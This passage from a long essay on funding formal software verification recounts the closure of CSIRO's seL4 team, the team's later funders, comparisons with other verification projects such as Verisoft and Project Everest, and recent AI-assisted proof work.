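CSIRO was an awkward rescuer, because the same budget had cut its own funding by A$115 million over four years. The two organisations began talks later in 2014 and announced Data61 in August 2015, with the technology entrepreneur Adrian Turner in charge. iTnews' *NICTA no more as CSIRO takes over* reported that NICTA would remain a separate legal entity until at least 1 July 2016, the day after its federal money ran out. CSIRO told staff that it had a "significant funding gap to close", and had earlier signalled that as many as 200 of NICTA's 350 staff could lose their jobs. (Delimiter's *Turnbull, Macfarlane praise NICTA, CSIRO merger after cutting funding to “the bone”* gives a total of more than 700 people, which probably includes PhD students.)

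The government provided some extra money for the merger in 2015, and the outcome was much milder than people had feared. According to the CSIRO Staff Association, the agency's union, the merger ended in 2016 with 13 redundancies, three of them forced.

That count probably understates the losses, because redundancy figures normally exclude people whose fixed-term contracts expire, and many of the seL4 team were on such contracts.

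### Why a successful team was easy to cut

Most of the detail about the next four years comes from Gernot Heiser's blog, microkerneldude. He was furious with CSIRO by the time he wrote about them, as the title of his post *A Story of Betrayal* (2022) suggests. He says that documents and witnesses support his factual claims, and he invited readers to request the documents under freedom-of-information law. CSIRO's public statements in 2021 dealt with the closure rather than these earlier years, so this part of the account relies on Heiser alone.

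Trustworthy Systems, the seL4 team, earned more outside money, mainly from DARPA and industry, than most other Data61 groups. It had used this money to hire people on contracts tied to projects, whereas most other Data61 staff had continuing posts. When money was short after the merger, managers could shrink the team by letting contracts expire, without making anyone redundant.

They justified the cuts by pointing to a "funding cliff". HACMS and several other projects were due to finish at about the same time, in early 2017, and the team had not yet signed anything to replace them. Heiser had expected a gap of about a year and had saved reserves to pay salaries through it. He says CSIRO took the reserves as soon as the team joined. A middle manager then told the team it should have planned better.

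The core team lost more than a quarter of its staff in a year. In April 2017 the director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which had run HACMS, wrote to Data61's management asking it not to cut the team's funding, apparently without much effect. Several large new projects arrived in 2017, as Heiser had predicted, but the team had fewer people to work on them, and it finished a key project very late.

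The reserves matter for anyone designing a funding scheme because contract income is uneven, and there is usually a gap between one programme and the next. NICTA could use block funding to cover a gap. A team funded by contracts has to save for it, which is possible only if its host lets it keep the savings.

Heiser tried to move the team to UNSW, where he was a professor, but he had almost no money there to pay people in the meantime. When he had a large project lined up in late 2017, Data61 offered better conditions to keep him. In exchange, he agreed to give CSIRO first refusal on any outside funding it was eligible to receive. Some grants could go only to a university, so the two institutions also agreed to share staff and settle the salary bill every quarter. UNSW ended up employing all the team's new recruits, even those who worked mainly for CSIRO, which helped Data61 stay within a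 limit on its own staff numbers.

This worked well until the next group of projects neared its end. In September 2020, Heiser writes, Data61 told UNSW that it would end funding for everyone UNSW had hired for Data61's projects, including some people on multi-year contracts. CSIRO had said publicly that it would absorb government cuts without redundancies, and by Heiser's account it did so by leaving UNSW to make people redundant.

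### The US Air Force grant

CSIRO returned US Air Force money about six months before it announced the closure. Journalists sometimes mention the returned money when covering the closure, but the closure cannot have caused the return.

The money was for research on time protection, which aims to stop one program from learning another's secrets through the time that operations take. The Australian Research Council had awarded the project about two-thirds of what the team requested. In 2019 the Air Force's Asian research office offered to cover part of the shortfall with a one-year grant that it could extend twice. The grant could have gone to UNSW, where the project already was, but the agreement required Heiser to offer it to CSIRO, which accepted.

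In October 2020 the Air Force office extended the grant for a second year. CSIRO accepted, sent an invoice and received the money, but decided a few weeks later to return it. Heiser asked CSIRO to pass the grant to UNSW, as it had once done with money from Intel for a colleague at another university. CSIRO refused, and the project lost the funding permanently. Heiser complained formally on 1 December. CSIRO dismissed the complaint on 4 March 2021, partly because he had not taken up an offer to put him in touch with the Air Force office, though he says he was already talking to them.

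The size of the grant is not public, and the reasons CSIRO gave at the time are known only through Heiser's complaint about them. He mentioned the returned money in a blog post in May 2021, well before the long 2022 account, so he at least did not invent the story later to explain the closure.

### April and May 2021

Three senior members of the team left before CSIRO announced anything. On 1 April 2021, June Andronick, Rafal Kolanski and Gerwin Klein, who had planned the original proof, told the seL4 mailing list that they would leave CSIRO on 13 April to start a company. Andronick (2021) wrote in the email that the company would verify seL4-based systems and other critical software. They founded it as Proofcraft on 14 April.

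On 5 May the team announced that it had extended the proof for RISC-V, a family of processors with an open design, down to the machine code that the processor runs. Heiser wrote in *RISC-V International and seL4 Foundation Announce New Security Milestone* (2021) that HENSOLDT Cyber had paid for the work. He was also that company's chief scientist for software.

Less than two weeks later, on 17 May, Data61's managers presented a new strategy to all staff. According to Heiser's notes, Data61 would do "fewer, bigger things" and focus on artificial intelligence. The team heard that week that it did not fit the strategy. The news was public by 21 May, and CSIRO confirmed it to the press. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* reported that the agency would "no longer maintain" the group and would move its members to AI projects or let them go.

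The restructure affected up to 70 posts across Data61. CSIRO expected to create about 100 new ones, including 30 for postdoctoral researchers, and to return to its previous size within two years. InnovationAus, which covers Australian technology policy, noted that the federal budget a week earlier had included A$124 million in new AI funding.

The two episodes therefore had different causes. In 2014 the government withdrew money from all of NICTA. In 2021 Data61 was about to hire more people than it lost, but its managers chose to spend the money on other work. They had the same discretion that NICTA's managers had used to support the team.

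Trustworthy Systems was already much smaller by then. Heiser counted about 14 full-time CSIRO staff and the equivalent of six more at UNSW, and said the team had lost more than half its people over the previous year. Most of that decline came before the three verifiers left. Their departure may have made the closure easier, but CSIRO did not give it as a reason.

### CSIRO's reasons

Larry Marshall, CSIRO's chief executive, explained the decision to a Senate committee on 3 June 2021. Sadler reported the hearing in *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*, and Heiser quotes the official transcript at length in *There’s more to it, Dr Marshall!* (microkerneldude, 2021), so there is little doubt about what Marshall said.

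He called the technology "very mature" and said that because it was open source, he found it hard to see how Australia could build an industry on it or gain a national benefit. CSIRO had concluded that a company based on seL4 was "not really feasible in Australia". CSIRO's priority was AI, where it expected to do more good.

CSIRO gave similar reasons elsewhere. A spokesperson told reporters that formal methods were a mature area and "now well supported outside the organisation". In a notice to the unions, CSIRO said Data61 would leave areas that lacked critical mass, were not at the scientific cutting edge "and/or" lacked market demand, without specifying which of these applied to seL4.

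Marshall also told the senators that NICTA had licensed the technology to Qualcomm for a one-off fee, and that it had since gone into two billion mobile devices without earning royalties. He warned them that he was unsure about Qualcomm, and he was wrong, because the kernel in those phones was the older L4. Heiser was right to correct him, but NICTA apparently made nothing from seL4, and that would have supported Marshall's argument just as well.

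### Heiser's reply

Heiser published his answers over the following months, beginning with *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* on his blog, microkerneldude. The title sarcastically restates CSIRO's position. He agreed that seL4 was mature enough for real products, but nobody had finished the proof for its new real-time scheduler or verified a version that ran on several processor cores, and the team lacked money for the multicore proof. Beyond the kernel, people still needed cheaper ways to verify device drivers, file systems and applications. He compared CSIRO's view to calling the combustion engine a solved problem once it had powered a car.

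Heiser was clearly right that important work remained, since the scheduler's proof took another five years. But CSIRO did not have to do that work itself, and its spokesperson's claim about outside support turned out to be partly true. Heiser himself wrote in 2022 that the group had spent too much of the previous few years on applied research and on helping companies use seL4, which he blamed partly on Data61's pressure to earn revenue. An outside review of Data61's science seems to have made a similar criticism, with remarks about living off the past that Heiser took to be about his group. He says managers had cut all mention of current research from the group's presentation to the reviewers. He also cites an internal review four years earlier that had ranked the team among Data61's six best.

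On the prospects for companies, Heiser emailed Marshall to point out that the team had already produced several start-ups, and that the latest, Proofcraft, was seven weeks old when Marshall spoke. Marshall acknowledged the email. Proofcraft is still in business in Sydney after more than five years. It sells specialist services, largely to government agencies and their contractors, which may not be the kind of industry Marshall meant.

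The argument about national benefit is harder to settle. Heiser named a Canberra company, Penten, whose seL4-based communication devices the Australian Army used every day, and a project for the Australian defence department to protect critical infrastructure. But the four companies he quoted to show that seL4 mattered for self-driving cars were all foreign, three Chinese and one American. Anyone can use an open-source kernel without paying Australia, so a national agency that judges research by its benefit to local industry has reason to hesitate. Most basic research can also be used abroad for free, though, and CSIRO did not explain why this should count against seL4 in particular.

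Heiser argued against the AI rationale that Data61 had promised to continue research on cybersecurity for AI systems. seL4, which had kept attackers out of an autonomous helicopter, seemed to him an obvious example. In *Dishonest and Contradictory* (microkerneldude, 2021), he noted that Data61 kept its blockchain research, which has less to do with AI. He also thought CSIRO contradicted itself by claiming both that seL4 lacked market demand and that outsiders supported it well. Both claims could be true, since firms may use a kernel and fix its bugs without wanting to pay for research on it. But the notice to the unions was too vague to test.

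### What happened to the outside contracts

CSIRO told its industry partners that it was "committed to deliver" on current projects while it was disbanding the only team that could do the work. Marshall and Heiser agree that UNSW took over contracts. Marshall presented these contracts as an advantage because they gave UNSW some income to support the team.

According to Heiser, though, one partner ended a multi-million-dollar project after paying most of the money. The project was already late because the team had lost so many people, and it was part of the contract that had led Data61 to keep him in 2017. Heiser names neither the partner nor the sum, and his account is the only source for the claim. CSIRO also ended its research agreement with UNSW early. Partners could transfer the other contracts only because UNSW had offered to pay the team's salaries. UNSW made that offer after CSIRO's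 announcement, without prior warning.

### Six months from UNSW

Within about two weeks, UNSW's School of Computer Science and Engineering offered to fund the team until the end of 2021. iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* also mentions reports that Li Auto, a Chinese maker of electric cars, and A*STAR, Singapore's science agency, were interested in acquiring the team.

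The press report does not say how much UNSW paid. Supporting 20 people for half a year would cost about A$2 million at the rate per person-year that Heiser's 2008 figures imply, before adjusting for 13 years of inflation. The contracts that moved to UNSW would have covered part of this.

Heiser expected to find enough new project money within six to twelve months, but his staff could not wait that long. Most had job offers within days of the announcement, and many accepted. In microkerneldude's *TS in 2022* (2022), he calls the period between the end of CSIRO's money and the arrival of new grants a "valley of death" and writes that the team would have died without the university. In 2016, he had wanted to use the team's own reserves to cover such a gap.

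The bridging money kept the group going, but many people still left, especially the operating-systems specialists. Heiser replaced them largely with students and recent graduates, so the group lost experience. Some of those who left had moved to other organisations that used seL4, so the project did not lose their skills. The remaining team kept working, and in August 2021 microkerneldude's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (2021) announced that Ryan Barry had finished a proof that one program on a 64-bit RISC-V processor cannot overwrite another's memory without permission.

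By March 2022 Heiser had raised more research money in ten months than in any previous year. He particularly valued controlling it. He wrote that at CSIRO he lost control of any money he brought in, while at UNSW he always knew how much he had and decided how to spend it. The team's recovery within a year is fairly good evidence that its main financial problem had been a temporary gap rather than a lasting lack of interest from funders.

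### The seL4 Foundation

In April 2020 the team set up the seL4 Foundation, a membership organisation within the Linux Foundation, so that the kernel would not depend on one employer. When CSIRO closed the team a year later, Vanessa Teague, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, told InnovationAus that seL4 could now continue without "the vagaries of government funding".

The Foundation had struggled to grow beyond about half a dozen members. In a conference talk, *The seL4 Foundation*, Heiser said that its membership revenue rose tenfold in around two months after the closure. Some of the new members were companies that his team had never heard of but that were already building seL4 into products. He thought they joined because they realised that the kernel itself was in danger. Before then, they had little reason to pay for something that CSIRO maintained for free.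 He also blamed the earlier slow growth on the kernel's difficulty for newcomers and CSIRO's slowness in handing over control of development.

Even after this growth, the Foundation was small. In *The seL4 Report*, Heiser (2022) compared its budget for that year with those of his group at UNSW and a planned consortium of car companies. The Foundation had 4% of the total, his group 14% and the consortium 82%. He added that military and industrial projects he had no part in were probably much larger than all three. The Foundation could therefore coordinate work on the kernel and pay to start a proof, but it could not fund a verification team long-term.

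It still attracts members. Those that joined in 2026 include the Australian National University, the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC and Riverside Research, an American non-profit that works for the US military and intelligence agencies. Riverside had bought Cog Systems, the firm started by former Open Kernel Labs engineers.

### Who has paid since 2021

Heiser wrote in 2022 that most of his group's support came from government organisations, and governments have paid for much of Proofcraft's work too. Government funding is still unpredictable, but the work now depends on several governments instead of one.

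| Funder | What it has paid for | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Research Council | Part of the time-protection research at UNSW | Since before the closure |
| UNSW | The team's salaries | Second half of 2021 |
| seL4 Foundation, then its member XCalibyte | Early parts of the C-level proof for the new scheduler | After April 2021 |
| Google | A gift towards a secure general-purpose operating system at UNSW | December 2022 |
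| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain | Proofs for 64-bit Arm processors | Results from 2024 to 2026 |
| Cyberagentur, Germany | Work by Proofcraft and UNSW in two larger projects | From January 2025 |
| DARPA | Work by Proofcraft and UNSW in the PROVERS programme | Under way in 2026 |

The Cyberagentur, a German government agency that funds high-risk cybersecurity research, joined the seL4 Foundation when it launched five projects on verified computer systems. The seL4 Foundation (2025) announced that two of them would improve seL4. Cyberagentur's *Secure systems* lists Proofcraft as a subcontractor of Kry10, a New Zealand company, and UNSW as a subcontractor of Plan-V in Munich. Both groups also belong to a team working for DARPA, which includes Collins Aerospace and Carnegie Mellon University, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical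 Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*.

Each funder pays for the work it needs. Proofcraft's part of the Kry10 project, for example, is to extend the proofs to a computer that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each processor core. In May 2021 Heiser said his team knew how to do multicore verification but couldn't afford it. The German project began more than three and a half years later and covers a design in which the cores share less than they would under a single kernel.

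### Eight years for a scheduler

Two results from 2026 show what this kind of funding can achieve and how long it takes. The larger one concerns mixed-criticality systems (MCS), in which vital tasks share a processor with software that nobody fully trusts. In a car, for instance, the program that controls the brakes might run next to a music player. The kernel must then limit processor time as strictly as it limits memory access, or the music player could delay the brakes. The MCS version of seL4 does this, but it required changes throughout the kernel, so the original proof did not cover it.

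The mixed-criticality extensions were available long before their proof. Lyons, a Data61 researcher, offered a first trial version on the mailing list in *Pre-release of mixed criticality seL4 extensions* and warned that it was unverified and probably contained bugs. The message is undated, but it came before another trial version, dated 13 April 2018, that Danis, Lyons and colleagues (2018) published in *seL4/seL4*. The team added the extensions to the main kernel on 19 November 2019, and the release notes from seL4 (2019) describe them as "under active verification".

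Proofcraft (2026) announced on 29 June 2026 that it had proved the C code correct for RISC-V. That was more than eight years after the 2018 trial version and six years and seven months after the main release. The original project had taken four years and four months to design the entire kernel and prove it correct.

During those years the MCS proof passed between several employers and funders. Data61 was working on it in 2019 and then lost most of the team. The seL4 Foundation paid for Proofcraft to start the proof that links the design to the C code. A donation from XCalibyte then paid for a framework of theorems covering about 500 C functions. The Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* announced the framework and appealed for more money. In the comments under *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) on his blog, microkerneldude, Heiser told a reader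 that the MCS verification was "not fully funded yet". Slides from seL4 in October 2024 listed the basic invariants as done and the refinement proofs as still in progress.

Nobody has published how many person-years the proof took, so it is impossible to separate the delay caused by missing money from the difficulty of the proof. Proofcraft says only that it took "considerable effort". A task that waits for donations between stages takes longer than the work itself requires. Klein, Andronick and Kolanski probably also helped by staying in the field, where they could carry on with a proof that had begun at their old employer. If they had taken jobs at large technology companies in 2021, a new team would have had to learn the existing proofs first.

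Users meanwhile had to choose between the verified kernel and the one with the real-time features they needed. Release notes from seL4 (2026), dated 22 July, say that a number of the bugs fixed in that version were found through the MCS proofs on RISC-V and 64-bit Arm. The Arm proof was still unfinished, and DARPA is paying for it through PROVERS.

### Steadier money for 64-bit Arm

The second result was Proofcraft's proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors, completed on 21 August 2026. It shows that, under stated assumptions, the kernel prevents a program from learning information it has no permission to see. Britain's NCSC supported the work. Proofcraft had announced two earlier proofs for these processors. The first, in April 2024, showed that the C code was correct, and the second, in April 2025, covered integrity, which stops programs from changing each other's data.

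These results came 12 and 16 months apart, and the same agency paid for the first and the last. The comparison with MCS is not quite fair, because the team had already proved the same properties on other processors and could adapt much of that work, whereas MCS changed what the kernel did. Still, a funder that returns for the next stage lets a small company keep the same specialists on the job, even without a ten-year agreement.

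Proofcraft also finished the proof for a smaller feature in time for the kernel release that introduced it. The feature, announced on 1 June 2026, is a more flexible way to divide processor time between isolated groups of programs. The security proofs had previously required one fixed timetable for as long as the system ran. A system can now use one timetable while it starts up and another afterwards.

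Some parts of the kernel remain unproved because no funder has chosen to pay for their proofs. In October 2024 the proofs covered 18 of seL4's 32 configurations, which differ in processor and features. The next release after July 2026 focused on fixing faults in unverified configurations and in code outside the proofs' scope. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of them.

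Finished work can also decay. In 2011 the team produced the first complete analysis of the longest time a protected kernel could take to respond, a figure engineers need for systems such as brakes. The analysis relied on a software tool and on timing figures for particular hardware, and both later became unusable. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) describes an attempt at UNSW to rebuild the analysis for RISC-V.

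## Did verification projects with other kinds of funding fare differently?

People study seL4 and CompCert because they succeeded. Anything the two had in common, including patient funding, may also have been present in failed projects that few people remember. To find out whether the funding mattered, we need to compare them with similarly ambitious projects funded on other terms. The few such projects are some American secure kernels of the 1970s and 1980s, the German projects Verisoft and Verisoft XT, DeepSpec at four US universities, and Microsoft's Project Everest.

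For each project, it helps to know whether the team had to finish one theorem about one system, whether the core people stayed, whether they could change their tools, and whether anyone paid for upkeep.

### Ten years without a proof of the code

The UCLA group that tried to verify a secure Unix completed only a fifth of its proofs. PSOS, another early attempt that Heiser listed in his 2008 talk, ran from 1973 to 1983, about twice as long as NICTA needed to design seL4 and prove it correct. Its designers wrote 17 layers of specification, from the hardware up to applications, and proved that some layers refined others, but they never completed a proof about the code itself.

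KIT, a minimal kernel from 1987, had a full proof of its code. But it had about a hundred lines of assembly and offered very basic services, and the proof applied to an idealised machine.

Heiser gives no budgets for these kernels, so they are weak evidence about the effect of funding terms. But PSOS does show that a long project is not enough. It had ten years, but work on what became Coq only began in the 1980s, and the tools of the time were probably too weak for a system of that size. KIT suggests how large a system those tools could handle.

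### A government consortium

Germany's research ministry funded Verisoft. According to DFKI, a German AI research centre that took part, the project was planned for eight years, but the ministry initially approved only the first four, from July 2003 to June 2007. CISPA's *Verisoft* lists seven universities and research institutes as partners, and companies including BMW, Infineon and AbsInt, which later sold CompCert.

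The partners wanted to verify an entire computer. *The Semantics Stack of the Verisoft XT Project* (Baumann 2018) describes its layers: a processor, a compiler for a small C-like language, kernels, and applications on top. Verisoft's proof, at about 245,000 steps, was the only formal proof Trustworthy Systems knew of that was larger than seL4's 200,000 lines, though the comparison is rough because steps and lines are different units. A fixed-term government project could therefore support proof work on the same scale as NICTA's. However, a computer with its own processor and language was of little use to anyone who had to run existing software.

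The ministry then funded a successor, Verisoft XT, from 2007 to 2010. In total, it funded about seven of the eight years in the original plan, but the targets changed halfway. University of Freiburg's *Verisoft XT* describes four industrial tasks, and two of the main targets were products that companies already sold.

The PikeOS verification project is the closest comparison with seL4, because both microkernels descend from L4 and the two teams worked at about the same time. PikeOS is used in aircraft and other embedded systems. In *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, Baumann, Beckert and colleagues (2012) report that they verified core parts of it, several thousand lines including the annotations the proof tool needed. They could not change the kernel to make it easier to verify, because customers were already using it. PikeOS also allows interruptions in many places, whereas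 the seL4 team had designed their kernel to handle most calls without interruption.

Their tool, VCC, reads annotations in the C source and searches for a proof automatically. It was still changing during the project, so the team started with simple functions whose specifications would need little rewriting. They came to think that writing specifications had replaced proofs as the main difficulty.

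One example is a call that changes a thread's priority and, according to the manual, returns the old one. But another thread can interrupt the call and change the priority first, so the returned value may not be the one the caller expects. Somebody has to notice this and decide what the kernel should do before anyone can prove that the kernel does it.

The other product was Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, which lets several operating systems share one machine. Reid puts it at about 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembly, roughly ten times the limit that the experts had given Heiser. When the funding ended in 2010, the team had verified some of the hardest parts of the code. But Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz admit in *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification* that they were "far from having an overall theory" of why the code as a whole was correct, "even on paper".

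The gap was serious. VCC assumes that a C program already has a working stack and well-behaved memory, but C code in a hypervisor has to set these up itself, so the reasoning might be circular. The team knew this from the start and had ideas for dealing with it, but had not worked out the details.

Some of the researchers continued the work. Cohen and colleagues report that researchers worked out much of the missing theory over the next two years, and Baumann lists doctoral theses from 2011 to 2018 and several textbooks. This later work mostly concerned simpler systems. The group's model of the processors that run Hyper-V is 300 pages long, so for its hardware proofs the group designed a simpler processor with a 44-page definition. One of the theses covers the verification of a small hypervisor instead of Microsoft's. Verisoft XT produced a body of theory and people who understood it, but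 it did not finish proving a theorem about a product.

### Parts instead of a whole

DeepSpec avoided the problem of one huge theorem by starting from systems that already had proofs. Penn Today reported that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave it $10 million over five years. At the seL4 team's cost per person-year, that would pay for about 70 person-years, though a person-year may cost more at American universities. seL4 and CompCert together took about 26 person-years up to 2009.

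The money supported six lead researchers at Princeton, Penn, Yale and MIT. In *Position paper*, Appel, Beringer and colleagues hoped that engineers would one day routinely build large verified systems from smaller verified parts. A talk by DeepSpec (2016) shows some of the parts they had in mind: CompCert, a verified kernel called CertiKOS, and Verifiable C, a system for proving properties of C programs.

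Each specification was meant to be used both in verifying the software that implements it and in verifying the software that depends on it. CompCert's proof, for example, relies on a definition of C, and so does a proof about a C program. Two groups working with the same definition are more likely to find mistakes in it, which partly answers the worry that the specification itself may be wrong.

DeepSpec is hard to judge as a success or a failure. It aimed to connect several research projects into proofs about whole systems, but its members could publish useful results about any one part without connecting it to the others. It also isn't an independent test of the funding, since it built on a compiler that Inria had already paid for.

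Its teaching had a clearer effect. The project ran summer schools and added to nearly two decades of course material on Rocq, and many graduate students learned to write proofs this way. Because the field has so few specialists, training them may have been as valuable as proving another theorem.

NSF has since raised the limit for Expeditions in Computing awards to $15 million and seven years, which would have covered the whole seL4 proof, including the pilot and the overrun. NSF was still inviting proposals for these awards in 2026.

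Project Everest received money from a scheme that Jeannette Wing started as director of Microsoft Research, similar to the NSF scheme she had helped create. According to *Project Everest*, a June 2026 retrospective by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, the Microsoft scheme gave successful teams three to five years of money for interns, developers, visitors and facilities, on top of regular support. This resembles the mix of salaries and grants behind CompCert. The retrospective gives no total.

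Everest began in 2016 with a five-year plan to build verified replacements for the software that secures web connections. At the start, 25 people expressed interest in taking part, including 21 at Microsoft and three at Inria. The central target was TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The two main parts of TLS are a handshake, in which two computers agree on secret keys, and a record layer, which uses those keys to protect the data.

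The team verified the record layer and a large library of cryptographic routines. It wrote a detailed proof of the handshake on paper but did not finish the machine-checked one. The pandemic ended the twice-yearly meetings that had held the group together. Then in 2020 the developers of the team's programming language, F\*, turned to putting Everest's EverParse into Windows. EverParse generates verified code for reading incoming data.

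Microsoft had good reason to prefer that job. Since 2021, code from EverParse has checked every network message passing through one part of the company's Azure cloud service. Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel use Everest's cryptography. More people probably depend on this code than on seL4 or CompCert. They didn't have to wait for the handshake proof, because each routine was useful by itself.

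The missing proof eventually came with Bert13, a newer implementation of TLS in the programming language Rust that builds on Everest's tools, libraries and paper proof. This security proof covers both the protocol and running code, but it is in several pieces, which different tools checked. Ahman and colleagues wonder whether a single theorem would make any real difference to the software's users.

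### The cases side by side

| Project | Funding and length | One theorem to finish? | Core people stayed? | Could change its tools? | Paid upkeep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | NICTA block funding, A$4–5 million, about 5 years | Yes; finished 2009 | Until 2021 | Yes | Yes, one piece at a time |
| CompCert | Permanent posts and grants, about 5 years to the 2009 proof | Yes, in stages; finished 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly from sales |
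| UCLA Secure Unix and PSOS | Budgets unknown; PSOS lasted 10 years | Yes; unfinished | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing finished to maintain |
| KIT | Budget unknown | Yes, for a tiny kernel; finished 1987 | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Verisoft | German ministry, 4 years | A whole computer; very large proofs | Some | Yes, building tools was one of its aims | None known |
| Verisoft XT | German ministry, 3 years | Yes, for existing products; unfinished | Some, who worked on theory | Yes, through Microsoft | None known |
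| DeepSpec | NSF, $10 million, 5 years | No, several linked systems | Probably; the leaders were academics | Yes, for the tools they had built | For CompCert; otherwise unknown |
| Project Everest | Microsoft Research and partners, 5 years planned | Yes for TLS, unfinished; many separate parts finished | Mostly | Yes, at high cost | Yes |

Control over proof tools hardly distinguishes the successful projects from the others. Heiser thought it "crucially important" to be able to fix a proof tool when it got in the way, and he praised the Isabelle developers in Munich for their help. The Everest team had even more control. It chose F\* over a more mature rival largely because the language's developers were in the project and willing to change it.

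Using that freedom to improve F\* took a significant part of the project's resources, and the language changed so fast that the cryptography team stayed on an old version in 2017 and 2018 and then needed nearly a year to catch up. A team is probably better off with a mature tool it can repair than a new one it can redesign, and seL4 and CompCert both had mature tools.

A project can stall even if its researchers stay. Three of the four researchers who wrote the Everest proposal were still at Microsoft ten years later, but the handshake proof stalled because the team's priorities changed, which can happen under any kind of funding.

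Verified software has mostly been maintained when it was in use. Ahman and colleagues report that developers still maintain more than a million lines of F\* code and proof, and the code in Azure ran for five years without incident. Companies have a reason to maintain software that their products contain, but nobody had a similar reason to maintain Verisoft's computer.

### How much of this was the funding?

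The seL4 and CompCert teams, the two that finished proving a large theorem about a complete system, could keep going when the work took longer than a normal grant. Verisoft XT had a fixed end date and did not finish. This fits the view that long-term funding matters, but several other explanations fit almost as well.

Size is the most obvious difference between the projects. Hyper-V had more than ten times as much C code as seL4, while KIT was tiny and its proof succeeded with the tools of 1987. Funding may have influenced size, though. A consortium of seven research institutes and several companies needs enough work for all of them, and a ministry that wants to help German industry will favour industrial products. NICTA's team only had to satisfy NICTA, so it could spend five years on one small kernel.

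Another explanation is that the successful teams wrote their own code. The seL4, CompCert and Everest teams designed their software for proof, which the Everest team considered a basic principle. The PikeOS and Hyper-V teams had to verify existing code as it was. In those two cases, this seems at least as important as the three-year limit. The theory needed for Hyper-V was still incomplete years after the project ended, so an extra year of ministry funding would not have produced the theorem.

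Timing matters too. PSOS came before good proof assistants, and multicore processors made Hyper-V harder to verify than a kernel that runs on one core. Exceptional people are a weaker explanation. Leroy and Klein were clearly exceptional, but Everest included people who had won a major prize for their earlier work on TLS, and they didn't finish verifying the handshake.

Eight or nine projects are too few to separate this many explanations, especially when smaller targets, better tools and more patient funders so often went together. The sample is also biased toward projects that published enough for people to remember them, and there is no count of the long proofs that researchers at places like NICTA and Inria began and quietly dropped. If there were many, patient funding would look less effective.

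Each project's history is better evidence than the comparison between them. If NICTA had stopped paying in April 2008, when its planned three years were over, seL4 would look much like PikeOS does now, a partly verified kernel with some good papers about it. The extension worked because the theory was sound and the remaining work mostly needed time, which was not true of Hyper-V.

Everest is the best evidence that a project can do well without finishing its largest theorem. A five-year award suits work whose parts are useful on their own. It is riskier for a proof that is of little use until it is complete, unless the funder can extend the award.

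Germany's newer programme takes the safer approach. Cyberagentur's *Cybersecurity of Complex Systems* describes about €42 million in funding over four years, following five preliminary studies. Some of the money pays for improvements to seL4, a kernel whose central proof Australia had already funded.

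## Has AI made proofs cheap enough to end the need for long funding?

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents needed only weeks to write proofs about real software that would once have taken specialists years. This may reduce the need for long funding, which at NICTA mostly gave people time to write one long proof. But somebody still has to decide what to prove and make sure that the computer checked what people think it checked. The AI projects provide some of the best evidence of how much work that is.

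### From single theorems to a whole compiler

At the start of 2026, AI results on seL4 still looked modest. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on existing seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 of the kernel's theorems whose proofs were withheld from training. It proved 51.67% of them. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems. The model was given each theorem along with the definitions and earlier results it needed, so it did not have to work out which invariants the kernel should have.

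Larger models could already do more. Galois' early blog post *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert as its "project manager". In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used the same agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, to prove one pass of CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Rocq's own language. The agent wrote all 7,800 lines of the proof in about 96 hours, with human guidance. Human experts had needed several months for the 5,300-line proof of a closely related pass, but the agent had that proof as a template, so the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage.

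The largest result of this kind is *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which moved the CompCert compiler and its proof from Rocq to Lean, a newer proof assistant popular with mathematicians. One expert directed many agents working in parallel between 11 August and 24 September 2026. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and on GPT-6-astra from 17 September. They turned 149,038 lines of Rocq into 391,963 lines of Lean and completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. The result covers one family of processors, x86-64.

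The expert first had the agents translate the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most of the proofs for later. Other agents compared these translations with the Rocq originals. Agents started on the remaining proofs only after this comparison, taking up to four at a time from the same file. The expert stopped the automatic process when 471 proofs remained and finished these in separate sessions, one file at a time. Of the expert's 1,071 messages over the six weeks, 951 were about organising the work. Three offered a technical idea, and an agent had to correct one of those.

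Six weeks of one person's time is about 0.12 person-years. seL4 took 22.7, nearly 200 times as much. But the agents were translating a proof that people had already found, and Wang and colleagues estimate that several dozen person-years have gone into CompCert by now. The six weeks also exclude the computing, which used at least 83.5 billion tokens, the fragments of text in which AI companies measure use.

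The researchers' next experiment is a better guide to the cost of new proofs. They gave GPT-6-astra 24 hours to make the compiler produce faster programs without breaking its theorem. With no further human input, it designed, wrote and proved three new optimisations. Two duplicate parts of a program so that the compiler can simplify each copy separately, and the third reorders instructions. In 2018, CompCert's developers had listed loop optimisation and instruction reordering as gaps, and neither had appeared in an official release by version 3.17.

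The test programs took 11.7% less time to run than when compiled with the original CompCert, though the Lean compiler takes about twice as long to compile them. Given the same amount of time, the same model reduced running time by only 2.3% on the Rocq version and added no new proved optimisation. The model made only one attempt in each language, so the difference may be partly due to luck.

### Weaker proofs about much more code

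Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, tried to verify as much existing software as possible. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs.

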